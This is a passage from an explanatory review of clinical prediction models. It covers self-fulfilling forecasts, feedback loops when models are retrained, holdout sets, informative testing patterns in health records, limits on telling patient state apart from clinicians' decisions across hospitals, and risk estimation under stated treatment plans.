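The new policy causes 100 more deaths, yet the forecast's AUROC rises. This happens because more of the patients who were forecast to do poorly now die, which makes it easier to tell apart those who die and those who survive.

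AUROC can also rise because care improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out whether a rise reflects better or worse care in a simple case, where one yes-or-no feature determines the forecast, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so AUROC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer.

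| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good forecast treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good forecast treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a poor forecast treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only patients with a poor forecast treated | Harm | Benefit |

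In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, some forecasts were harmful even though their AUROC rose, including when treatment effects were moderate. In some of these cases, AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is a guide to past mistakes, and the researchers don't recommend using it to evaluate new models.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling forecast worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO (heart and lung support) only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the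 predicted chance falls to 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because it hasn't given ECMO to any patients like this one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback loops, compares this kind of problem to lending, where a bank has repayment data only for the loans its earlier model led it to approve.

This problem existed before machine learning. For example, physicians may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect a poor outcome. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that the death then follows directly from the forecast, so it can't show whether the forecast was right, even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a forecast "operative" when it changes how the outcome came about but not the outcome itself, and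 argues that these forecasts also prevent physicians from learning.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. When clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the treatment prevents half of the events among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the hospital will see a rate of 20% and may conclude that the model overestimates risk.

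A hospital that judges models by accuracy might then withdraw one that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital previously treated similar patients alike, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment decisions. If the model predicted a 40% risk for a group of patients and 40% of such patients still have the event after its introduction, either clinicians didn't change the treatment or the change made no difference.

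Retraining on these data teaches the model that high-risk patients are fairly safe. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, mention a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose there are many such patients and clinicians treat a percentage of them equal to the predicted risk. Then

observed risk = 50% − 40% × (predicted risk)

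The first model correctly predicts a 50% risk, so clinicians treat half of the patients and the observed risk falls to 30%. A model retrained on these records predicts 30%. Clinicians now treat fewer patients and the risk rises to 38%. In the next two rounds the risk is 35% and then 36%, and the forecast settles at about 36%. From then on it matches the observed risk, but almost two thirds of the patients go without a treatment that would cut their risk from 50% to 10%.

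Evidence that retraining can worsen forecasts comes mainly from simulation. One study used 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). It simulated retraining a model already in use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models could impair their own later performance and that of other models. A forecast of death can therefore spoil the data for forecasting kidney injury, because clinicians who respond to it also affect whether the patient develops kidney injury.

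Developers already face this problem. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the score's fourth version and warns that general practitioners had access to the third version and may have acted on it.

### How a hospital can tell these effects apart

Tracking accuracy is cheap, but it can't separate a successful warning from an outdated model. The most informative comparison comes from withholding the score from a random group of patients, known as a holdout set. These patients can have every treatment that others can, but their physicians don't see the score. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group of patients. The hospital could then see any of these patterns:

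| Deaths, score shown | Deaths, score withheld | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | The forecast is right and showing it saves lives |
| 20% | 20% | The forecast is too high, perhaps because care has improved |
| 60% | 40% | Showing the forecast does harm |
| 40% | 40% | The forecast is right but showing it changes nothing |

The first two rows have the same accuracy among patients whose scores are shown, although the hospital should keep the first model and update the second. The withheld group also provides safe data for retraining, because the score hasn't influenced their care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the hospital must choose this group in advance. Patients whose physicians saw a score and decided against treatment can't be used instead, because those physicians had already used the forecast.

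The harm falls on the patients whose scores are withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated this harm for ASPRE, a score that helps clinicians decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best size for the group without scores was 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A smaller group would make the retrained score less accurate for everyone else, and a larger one would deny the score to more women than necessary. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the group without scores, out of about 8,200 in the whole population. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data, and the harm would be much greater for a score that prevents many deaths.

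*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose which patients go without a model's score. Simple random selection gives the best data, but asking everyone for consent would probably bias the sample, and not asking means withholding something useful from people without their knowledge. Selecting whole hospitals or regions lets each physician treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Volunteers have agreed to go without the score, but they are unlikely to resemble other patients. The paper concludes that withholding the score may be unjustifiable even with consent if it could seriously harm the patients.

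Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial, such as CONCERN, the best test of whether a score helps. Such a trial detects harm and benefit regardless of how AUROC changes. Comparing outcomes before and after the score is introduced is cheaper, but anything else that changed in the same period could explain the difference. Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time patients and practice may have changed so much that the model needs updating and retesting. A trial also can't detect drift after it ends, but a hospital can monitor for it by permanently withholding the score from a small group of patients.

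A hospital could also randomize the treatment itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues studied this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), using a simulated model for unplanned readmission in which clinicians choose between a follow-up appointment within five days and no extra follow-up. If the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities, it can measure the model's accuracy under each option. This is acceptable for an appointment, but not for a treatment that physicians believe a patient needs.

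Feng and colleagues compared three monitoring procedures with randomized treatment, three without, and a naive one that ignored the model's influence on care. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. The most sensitive check tested whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, and it worked about as well without randomization. Monitoring without randomization would be much cheaper, but it works only if the record contains everything that influenced the clinicians' choice of treatment.

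## Separating the patient's state from the decision to measure

A network that learned how diseases progress separately from how clinicians work would have less to relearn when a hospital changed its practices. Researchers have tried to build one by modelling the decision to measure alongside the measurements, by giving more weight to patients who rarely appear, by training networks on timing and values as separate tasks, and by looking for patterns that hold at every hospital. Each method depends on an assumption that the record usually can't confirm. A 2026 proof shows why observational records alone can't replace such assumptions.

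### One hidden number for each patient

Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, propose a statistical model called GIVEHR that describes visits, orders and results together. In simplified form,

visit rate = baseline rate × exp(γ·X + σU)

P(test done | visit) = Φ(α·X + δU)

test value = baseline value + β·X + θU + noise

X holds the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age and chronic disease, and Φ turns any number into a probability. U is a hidden number for each patient that represents unrecorded traits, such as frailty or how readily the person sees a doctor. The weights σ, δ and θ set how strongly U affects visits, orders and values, respectively. GIVEHR estimates U from the number of visits, so a patient with 40 visits gets a high U if their recorded characteristics predict 10. If σ and θ are both positive, the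 model predicts higher values for this patient too, and corrects for the patient's overrepresentation in the data.

This works if U and the recorded characteristics account for every link between the patient's values and the timing of visits and tests. U is fixed for each patient, so it can represent long-standing frailty but not how unwell the patient looks on a given afternoon, which can lead a physician to order a test.

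Yang and colleagues used simulated patients to compare how well GIVEHR and 20 other methods recovered the effect of a yes-or-no characteristic on a test value. They set the true effect at −0.50. In the scenario below, a hidden trait influenced both visits and test orders.

| Method | Average estimate (truth: −0.50) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no correction | −0.31 |
| Three methods that correct for visits only | About 0.01 |
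| EHRJoint, which also models orders, but only from recorded characteristics | −0.18 |
| GIVEHR | −0.50 |

Methods that corrected only for visits gave a worse estimate than no correction. They assume that every visit produces a measurement, so they attribute distortion from selective testing to the visits.

GIVEHR did less well when a patient's previous result influenced the next visit, as often happens when a clinic calls people back after a bad test, and its average estimate was then −0.17. EHRJoint and the ordinary model did worse, with average estimates of 0.22 and 0.57, which have the wrong sign. In a simpler scenario where recorded characteristics explained the orders, a plain average of each patient's results had a smaller typical error than GIVEHR (0.11 against 0.18), because GIVEHR has to estimate much that isn't needed there.

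The real data came from All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' health records. Yang and colleagues studied how blood test results relate to neighbourhood income among 206,013 adults. Clinicians order these tests selectively. Even among people with at least one glucose result, the median person had one at only 9.1% of outpatient visits. With no correction, HbA1c was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in income, and correcting for visits alone changed this little. The estimated decrease was about 15% with EHRJoint and 22% with GIVEHR.

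Nobody knows the true figure. A 22% difference is the gap between an HbA1c of 6.0% and one of 4.7%. That seems large for a difference of one standard deviation in the average income of a three-digit ZIP code area, so GIVEHR may be correcting too much.

### Giving more weight to patients who rarely appear

Weighting is simpler because it needs no model of the patient's hidden state. Suppose a clinic has 100 healthy patients who come once a year with an HbA1c of 5.5%, and 100 patients with diabetes who come four times a year with an HbA1c of 8%. The average of the 500 recorded values is 7.5%, but the average across patients is 6.75%. If each value from a patient with diabetes gets a weight of one quarter, the weighted average is also 6.75%.

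In practice, researchers estimate how often each kind of patient appears and divide by it. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024), the paper that introduced EHRJoint, gives the usual form:

weight = 1 / exp(γ·W)

W can include past results and other history as well as fixed characteristics. The method assumes that, given this history, a visit now is unrelated to the patient's current value. *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (2018) warns that the weights must account for everything related to the observation process, or bias remains. If the clinic's data didn't distinguish the two groups, every value would get the same weight and the average would return to 7.5%.

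In simulations by Yang and colleagues, weighting missed the true effect by only about 0.004 when recorded characteristics explained the visits and orders. In the scenario with the hidden trait, weighting was one of the three visits-only methods that missed it by 0.51 and so found no effect.

The same weighting can be used to train a neural network. *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time* (2023) describes TESAR-CDE, a sequence model that forecasts both a patient's outcome and how likely an observation is at each moment. Training gives more weight to errors at moments when observations are unlikely. The method covers only cases where the observed history explains when measurements happen, so it has the same weakness as the clinic example.

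### Training on timing and values as distinct tasks

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, train a network to forecast the care process as well as the outcome. Their model, DeepJoint, uses an LSTM to read the laboratory tests from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. Its running summary feeds three smaller networks, which forecast when the next tests will come, which of 21 tests they will include, and how long the patient will survive. In outline,

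loss = (1 − α) × survival loss + α × (weighted timing loss + weighted test-choice loss)

where α sets how much the care process counts.

The argument for this is that a summary that must serve several tasks should change less when the inputs shift a little. The theorem behind it holds only for vanishingly small shifts, and Jeanselme and colleagues accept that differences between hospitals are unlikely to be that small. They also assume that only the pattern of testing changes, not the patients or their outcomes.

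The researchers used weekends as a natural experiment because, among 31,692 patients in MIMIC-III, clinicians ordered fewer tests for weekend patients who went on to do well than for similar weekday patients. The researchers trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, and evaluated both on weekend patients. The table shows the difference in C-index, a ranking measure like AUROC but for survival times.

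| Model | At 7 days | At 30 days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| LSTM with missing-value indicators and time gaps as inputs | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| GRU-D | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| LSTM that ignores the pattern of testing | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The standard deviations are between 0.009 and 0.017, so the data don't clearly separate DeepJoint from an LSTM that simply receives the indicators. In the last row, removing information about testing didn't help, although developers often remove it in the hope that a model will transfer better to new settings. Weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes than weekday patients, so the experiment changed more than test ordering.

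DeepJoint is trained to predict clinicians' next orders from its summary of the patient's record, so the summary retains information about clinicians' habits. This may help a forecast stay accurate after a small change in those habits, but it doesn't show which part of the forecast comes from the patient.

SurvivEHR, the record model that treats timing and values as independent, comes closer to a separation. Its loss uses

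P(time, value | code, history) = P(time | code, history) × P(value | code, history)

Under this assumption, the forecast distribution of troponin values is the same whether the test is repeated after an hour or after a day. That is doubtful, since a worried physician repeats the test sooner. ORA drops the assumption by forecasting time and value together on one grid.

In the comparison by Jing and colleagues, SurvivEHR and ICareFM forecast laboratory values better than ORA but did much worse on the other tasks. SurvivEHR also performs poorly when many events happen at once, so we can't tell from these results how much the independence assumption reduces performance.

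Whichever loss developers choose, the network learns values only from tests that somebody ordered. It estimates P(value | ordered, history), which may differ a lot from the distribution of values untested patients would have had. In the earlier white cell count example, 17% of tested patients had an infection, compared with 1.3% of untested patients. The training loss doesn't penalize wrong predictions for the untested patients.

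### Looking for patterns that hold at every hospital

Another approach assumes that biology is the same everywhere while practice varies, so a model should keep the patterns that hold at every hospital and drop the rest. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) describes several ways to train for this. CORAL pushes a network's internal activations to be similar across patients from different hospitals. VREx penalises differences in the model's error between hospitals. Fishr matches the adjustments that training makes on each hospital's data, and GroupDRO gives the most weight to the hospitals where the model does worst.

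According to Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, large tests of such methods have had mixed or negative results, and the methods often fail to beat simple baselines. They tried a method with a clearer causal rationale. Vasopressors raise blood pressure everywhere, but the link between getting a vasopressor and dying depends on which patients a hospital gives them to. Anchor regression tries to discourage a model from relying on links of that kind:

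loss = Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ n × (mean error at the hospital)²

The first sum runs over patients and the second over hospitals, each with n patients. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model that forecasts too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel overall. The guarantee assumes that hospitals differ by shifts that add up linearly, and that a new hospital differs in the same directions as the training hospitals, but by more.

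The researchers used data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases on three continents, training on some databases and testing on others. They also built a version from decision trees, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. When forecasting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the tree version lowered the squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital, the database least similar to the others. For several databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many of them to match the improvement.

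These gains came from using the best γ for each database, which is hard to choose in advance. Testing on the more typical hospitals suggested values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the unusual ones. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the external one, so an unusual hospital may do better to collect a small amount of its own data.

The method also helped when Londschien and colleagues replaced hospital identity with diagnosis codes assigned at the end of the stay, even though this violates the theory's assumptions. They take the result as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the penalty helps for reasons unrelated to the causal argument. If so, better forecasts at a new hospital would be weak evidence that the model had separated biology from care.

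### Why one dataset can't divide the credit

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove limits on separating the patient's state from the decision to measure. They ask which quantities are identified, meaning that the observed data and the stated assumptions determine a single answer. For a single dataset, the question is how much of a test's predictive information comes from its value and how much from the decision to order it.

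Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have a lactate test. Of the 200 with high lactate, 80 die, and of the 200 with low lactate, 20 die. Among the 600 untested patients, 60 die. The order alone is informative, since 25% of tested patients die, compared with 10% of untested patients. To find out what the value adds across all 1,000 patients, we would need the lactate levels of the 600. We would have the same records whether lactate was much the same in the untested patients who died and those who survived, or high in nearly all who died and low in nearly all who survived. In the first case, knowing the levels would not have helped predict which of them died, and in the second it would have predicted nearly every outcome.

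Shahin and colleagues prove this for any test whose ordering can depend on the patient's level. In their small example, two different assumptions about the untested patients' levels fit the same data, but the value and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome under one assumption and 0.556 under the other. (One bit is what we learn from a fair coin toss.) More patients wouldn't help, because the missing levels belong to people whom clinicians chose not to test.

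Researchers often fill the gap for untested patients with a code such as −1. If four patients have lactate entries of 4.2, 1.1, −1 and −1, the entries show who had the test, so the "value" column contains the whole ordering decision. Partial information decomposition, a method for splitting information into shared and unique parts, then gives the same result whatever the data: the order has no unique information, and all its information is shared with the value. If physicians order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, and the actual numbers add nothing, the method will still attribute the predictive power of the physicians' suspicion to lactate.

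Newer models use more elaborate versions of the code. *Mind the Missing* (Kwon, Yoon and Lee, 2025) gives each untested laboratory variable a "Not measured" marker that the network learns to interpret. Like missing-value indicators, this is a reasonable way to improve a forecast, but it puts the decision to measure into the input.

Other encodings don't solve the problem either. Analysing only tested patients removes the ordering decision from the data, and filling the gaps with estimates makes the answer depend on how the researcher made those estimates.

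The experiments in which researchers deleted the numerical values from a model's input are still valid, but they show only what the recorded numbers add to the rest of the record.

### Two hospitals with identical biology

Comparing hospitals looks like a way out. Shahin and colleagues use a small example to show why it isn't. Two hospitals, called North and South here, use the same network to flag patients at high risk of sepsis. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die within 30 days and 20% of the others do. The only difference is case mix, because 30% of North's patients have sepsis and 70% of South's do. For 1,000 patients at each,

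| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270, of whom 216 die | 630, of whom 504 die |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70, of whom 14 die | 30, of whom 6 die |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 230 of 340 (67.6%) | 510 of 660 (77.3%) |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | 150 of 660 (22.7%) | 110 of 340 (32.4%) |

Flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at South than at North, and so are unflagged ones. Sepsis is more common at South, so about 95% of its flagged patients have sepsis, compared with 79% of North's. A researcher who assumed that biology is constant might wrongly conclude from the death rates that South gives worse care.

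Now suppose instead that the flag is always right, that 34% of North's patients and 66% of South's are in the high-risk state, and that South's care is worse. Of the high-risk patients, 67.6% die at North and 77.3% at South, compared with 22.7% and 32.4% of the others. This account produces the same numbers of flagged and unflagged patients and the same deaths as the first. But here, moving a high-risk patient from North to South raises the risk of death by 9.6 points, while in the first account it doesn't change the risk.

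About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough to detect the gap with 80% power. Millions more would make the estimate precise but would not show which explanation is correct. The earlier example, in which heart-failure codes came to 8% at both hospitals, is a simpler case of the same problem.

We need knowledge from outside the data to dismiss the second account on the grounds that nobody believes a flag is always right. Shahin and colleagues show that an equivalent account also exists in which the network's summary is imperfect and the case mix differs.

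The example also shows how training that rewards stability can go wrong. Suppose a developer pools data from the two hospitals and applies the anchor penalty with a very large γ, using the flag as the only input. The penalty forces the average forecast at each hospital to match its average death rate, 38% at North and 62% at South. Only forecasts of 87.5% for flagged patients and 12.5% for unflagged patients meet this requirement. Both forecasts are wrong at both hospitals, although the biology and the care are identical.

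### What agreement and disagreement between hospitals show

Shahin and colleagues prove that patients with the same summary will have the same outcomes at every hospital if three things are true:

- The patient's state affects the outcome in the same way everywhere.
- Neither the test order nor the network's summary affects the outcome by itself.
- Patients with the same summary have the same mix of true states at every hospital.

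A reliable disagreement therefore shows that at least one of these is false, but it doesn't show which one. In the example, the last one is false, because flagged patients at South are more often septic.

Agreement between the two hospitals' death rates is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose South's care is better than North's, so that 70.4% of its patients with sepsis die and 10.4% of those without it. Then 67.6% of its flagged patients and 22.7% of its unflagged patients die, exactly as at North, because the better care offsets the sicker case mix.

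Shahin and colleagues show that for almost all possible values of the death rates, case mix and error rates, an exact cancellation like this doesn't happen. A near-cancellation could still leave a gap too small to detect. If the outcomes agree across many pairs of hospitals and many kinds of test, it becomes more believable that all three conditions hold. Delphi-2M's results in Denmark give weaker support of this kind, because they concern only how the model ranks people.

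Researchers can also work out how much of a gap case mix could explain. If the flag's error rate is e at both hospitals, the share of patients with sepsis is

(share flagged − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an error rate of 5%, this gives a sepsis prevalence of 32% at North and 68% at South, and the flag is right for 90% and 98% of flagged patients. Case mix could then produce a mortality gap of at most 7.5 points between the two hospitals' flagged patients, even if everyone with sepsis died and nobody else did. It could explain the observed gap of 9.6 points only if the error rate were at least about 6.3%. If expert review of the flag found an error rate of 2%, case mix couldn't be the whole explanation, and the care or the biology would have to differ. If the model must also fit the unflagged patients, the error rate has to be exactly 10% for patients in the same state to have the same outcomes at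 both hospitals.

### Tests done on everyone

The ambiguity shrinks when clinicians don't choose whom to test. Hospitals take a complete blood count and a basic metabolic panel from nearly every inpatient, so there is hardly any ordering decision to separate from the patient's state. The gap between North and South comes from case mix and an imperfect flag, so this alone doesn't explain it. Shahin and colleagues prove that it can be explained in two situations.

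One is a test that captures everything about the patient's state that matters for the outcome. Every patient must take it, the assay must work the same way at every hospital, and every state must occur at every hospital. Researchers can then compare patients with the same result, and any remaining difference in outcomes means that the effect of the state differs between hospitals. A perfect sepsis test would show that 30% of patients at North and 70% at South have sepsis, and that at both hospitals 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of those without it. The hospitals would therefore differ in how common sepsis is but not in its effect on death. Few real tests come close. Doctors can learn a lot about heart muscle from troponin but little about an infection in the same patient.

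The other situation needs only two imperfect yes-or-no tests, again done on everyone. It assumes that patients are either sick or not, that each test is equally accurate at both hospitals, and that, once we know whether a patient is sick, the tests' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The share of patients who are sick must also differ between the hospitals. The two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination add up to 100%, so each hospital provides three independent numbers, and the two together provide six.

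The six unknowns are the share of sick patients at each hospital and how often each test is right in sick and in healthy people. The equations have one sensible solution. Once the tests' error rates are known, the deaths among patients with positive and negative results give the death rates of sick and healthy patients at each hospital. This solution is possible because North and South differ in case mix, which also caused the confusion between them. If the case mix were the same, the second hospital would only repeat the first one's numbers, leaving three equations for five unknowns.

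It is hard to guarantee that two tests make independent mistakes. C-reactive protein and the white cell count both rise after major surgery, so they would often be wrong about the same patients if used as tests for infection. Still, a laboratory can investigate how its assays fail, but it cannot check whether two hospitals treat similar patients alike.

### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes the network is fixed, but many models continue training at a new hospital, which changes the summary being compared. The proof also covers only a single point in time, so it leaves out the cycle in which a result changes the treatment and the treatment changes the next result.

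The most restrictive assumption is that testing has no effect on the outcome except through the patient's state. In the chest-pain case, a high troponin leads to heparin and perhaps a stent, so the test changes the patient's chances. Shahin and colleagues say that the problem takes a different form when testing affects the outcome in this way. They count deaths only from the end of the period in which clinicians could have done the test. Otherwise, when a patient died before anyone could draw blood, the missing test would look like a cause of death.

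Other simplifications make the proof conservative. It assumes that the network's summary relates to the patient's state in the same way at every hospital. If that relation also varied, even more accounts would fit the same data. The proof doesn't rule out useful bounds, as the calculation with the flag's error rate shows.

### Changing who gets tested

A hospital can also supply the missing information by ordering some tests for reasons unrelated to the individual patient. In the lactate example, nobody knows the levels of the 600 untested patients. If the hospital tested a random tenth of them, the 60 results would be a fair sample of all 600, and researchers could begin to separate what the level predicts from what the order predicts. Only about six of those 60 would die, so the hospital would have to keep testing at random for some time to get a useful estimate.

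Shahin and colleagues suggest introducing a new testing guideline at different times in different wards. If the order is random, the wards that have switched and those that haven't should have similar patients, so comparing their death rates would show whether the extra testing itself changes outcomes. This would check the assumption that it doesn't, which fails for troponin and heparin.

Natural variation in testing is cheaper to study, but it separates the patient's state from the decision to measure less cleanly. The emergency teams in the study of missed heart attacks are a good example, because some tested more readily than others and patients mostly couldn't choose their team. Weekends are a worse example, because the patients change along with the staffing. Jeanselme and colleagues plan to look at July, when new doctors start work in American hospitals and ordering habits may change.

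## Forecasting risk under a stated treatment plan

Hospitals can give an extra blood test to a random sample of patients, but they can rarely withhold treatment at random from people who seem to need it. Researchers forecasting a patient's risk under a particular treatment plan therefore usually start from ordinary records. Whether this works depends on why clinicians treated some patients and not others.

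### Whose risk, from when, and under which plan

The quantity to estimate is

risk = P(T[a] < τ | X)

where X is what the record shows about the patient on the day of the forecast, T[a] is the time until the outcome if the patient follows plan a from that day on, and τ is how far ahead the forecast looks.

In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven apply this to the American waiting list for liver transplants, using data on 43,190 people who joined it between January 2014 and April 2019. A forecast can start on any day when a patient is still waiting, and it gives the risk of death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average forecast was 11.7% with a transplant now and 54.1% with no transplant now or later. The second plan rules out later transplants because it would otherwise include people who get a liver next month, whose risk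 would be lower.

A plan also has to be possible to carry out. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on the records of more than 300,000 patients. They then changed the age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) of hospital patients with covid-19 and simulated the next seven days. No clinician can set a patient's C-reactive protein, and the consequences of a higher value depend on what raised it. The simulation is useful for forecasting what happens to a different kind of patient, but it doesn't forecast outcomes under a plan.

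### Three assumptions

Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, set out when ordinary records are enough. They write Y[a] for the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, and A for the treatment the patient actually got. Records show P(Y | A = a, X), the outcomes of people who got the treatment. The target is P(Y[a] | X), the outcomes if everyone with the same record got it. Two assumptions link them:

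- Consistency: for patients who got treatment a, the recorded outcome Y is the same as Y[a]. This fails if the plan is vague. "Give fluids" could mean half a litre or four litres, with different results.
- No unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same X, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under it.

Together they give

P(Y | A = a, X) = P(Y[a] | A = a, X) = P(Y[a] | X)

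Consistency justifies the first equals sign, and the absence of unmeasured confounding justifies the second. Estimation also needs positivity, which means that for every kind of patient, clinicians sometimes chose treatment a. If a plan covers several decisions, these conditions must hold at each one, given everything recorded up to then.

Researchers can look for failures of positivity by counting how many patients of each kind got each treatment. They can't check for unmeasured confounding this way because the confounders are missing from the records. In their review of disease-trajectory models, Feng and colleagues say the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds when clinicians base their decisions entirely on recorded information, which is a demanding condition on a hospital ward. Schulam and Saria also assume that the timing of measurements gives no extra information about the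 values, an assumption that informative measurement often violates.

### Weighting patients by the treatment they got

In the constructed example of 1,000 flagged patients, half were severely ill, and physicians treated all of those and 80% of the mildly ill. Suppose the hospital now records severity. Inverse-probability weighting lets each patient stand in for similar patients who were treated differently:

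weight = 1 / P(the treatment this patient got | the patient's record)

A mildly ill patient had an 80% chance of treatment, so each of the 400 treated ones gets a weight of 1.25, and together they represent all 500. The severely ill patients were certain to get treatment and have a weight of 1. The number of deaths if everyone had treatment is then

60 × 1 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 of 1,000, or 8%

This is the true figure. The unweighted death rate among treated patients was 8.4%.

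Weighting can't recover the 30% risk without treatment, because no severely ill patient went untreated and their weight would be 1/0.

Now suppose a shortage of beds, which has nothing to do with how ill anyone is, leaves 10% of the severely ill patients untreated.

| | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 450 | 54 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 60 |
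| Mild, treated | 400 | 16 | 1/0.8 | 500 | 20 |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 25 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 250 |
| Mild, untreated | 100 | 10 | 1/0.2 | 500 | 50 |

The weighted death rates are both correct, at 80 of 1,000 (8%) with treatment and 300 of 1,000 (30%) without it. The unweighted rates would be 8.2% and 23.3%.

The 30% estimate now depends largely on 50 people. Each death among them changes it by one percentage point, so if 20 had died instead of 25, the estimate would have been 25%. Rare treatment choices produce large weights, which make estimates unstable.

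When a plan covers several decisions, the weight is the product of the weights for each one. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients with sepsis, a coin toss decided who got fluids, and clinicians later gave a vasopressor to half of those whose blood pressure was low. Suppose we want the risk with fluids and no vasopressor. Patients with low pressure had a one-in-two chance of fluids and then a one-in-two chance of no vasopressor, so those who followed the plan get a weight of 4. Patients with normal pressure never got a vasopressor, so their weight is 2. There were 100 patients of the first kind, of whom 40 died, and 800 of the second, of whom 80 died:

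(40 × 4 + 80 × 2) / (100 × 4 + 800 × 2) = 320 / 2,000 = 16%

The two ordinary estimates, with and without adjustment for blood pressure, both missed this figure.

### Simulating forward with the g-formula

The g-formula averages the outcome rates over the patients, without using the probability of each treatment. For a single decision, this is the average over severity that earlier gave the 30% risk without treatment. With treatment, the same average is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%.

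With several decisions, the formula also needs to know how patients respond at each step. If x₁ is what the record shows after the first step of the plan, x₂ after the second, and so on, then

P(Y if treated as a | X) = Σ P(x₁ | X, a) × P(x₂ | X, x₁, a) × … × P(Y | X, x₁, x₂, …, a)

where the sum runs over every course the patient's record could take under the plan. For the sepsis patients there were only two courses, low or normal blood pressure.

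Real patients have too many possible courses to add up, so researchers simulate them. A model draws the patient's next readings, the program sets the next treatment to what the plan prescribes, and the model draws again. After many runs, the forecast risk is the share that ended in death.

*Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a version that works backwards and needs no simulation. Researchers train a model to predict the outcome from the full history, then use it to predict each patient's outcome with the last treatment changed to the planned one. They train another model to forecast that prediction from the history one step earlier, and repeat this back to the start. For the sepsis patients, this replaces each outcome with a predicted risk of 40% or 10%, depending on blood pressure. Averaging over everyone who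 got fluids gives 16% again.

Weighting requires a good model of clinicians' choices, while the g-formula requires a good model of patients. Errors in the g-formula can accumulate because each step builds on the one before, as *DeepBlip* (2025) points out. The g-formula can also fail without warning. In the original example, where no severely ill patient went untreated, weighting fails visibly because it requires dividing by zero. A neural network used for the g-formula would still estimate those patients' untreated risk, by extrapolating from the mildly ill.

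Doubly robust methods combine the two routes. If m is the outcome model's forecast for a patient under the plan, the estimate is the average over all patients of

m + weight × (Y − m)

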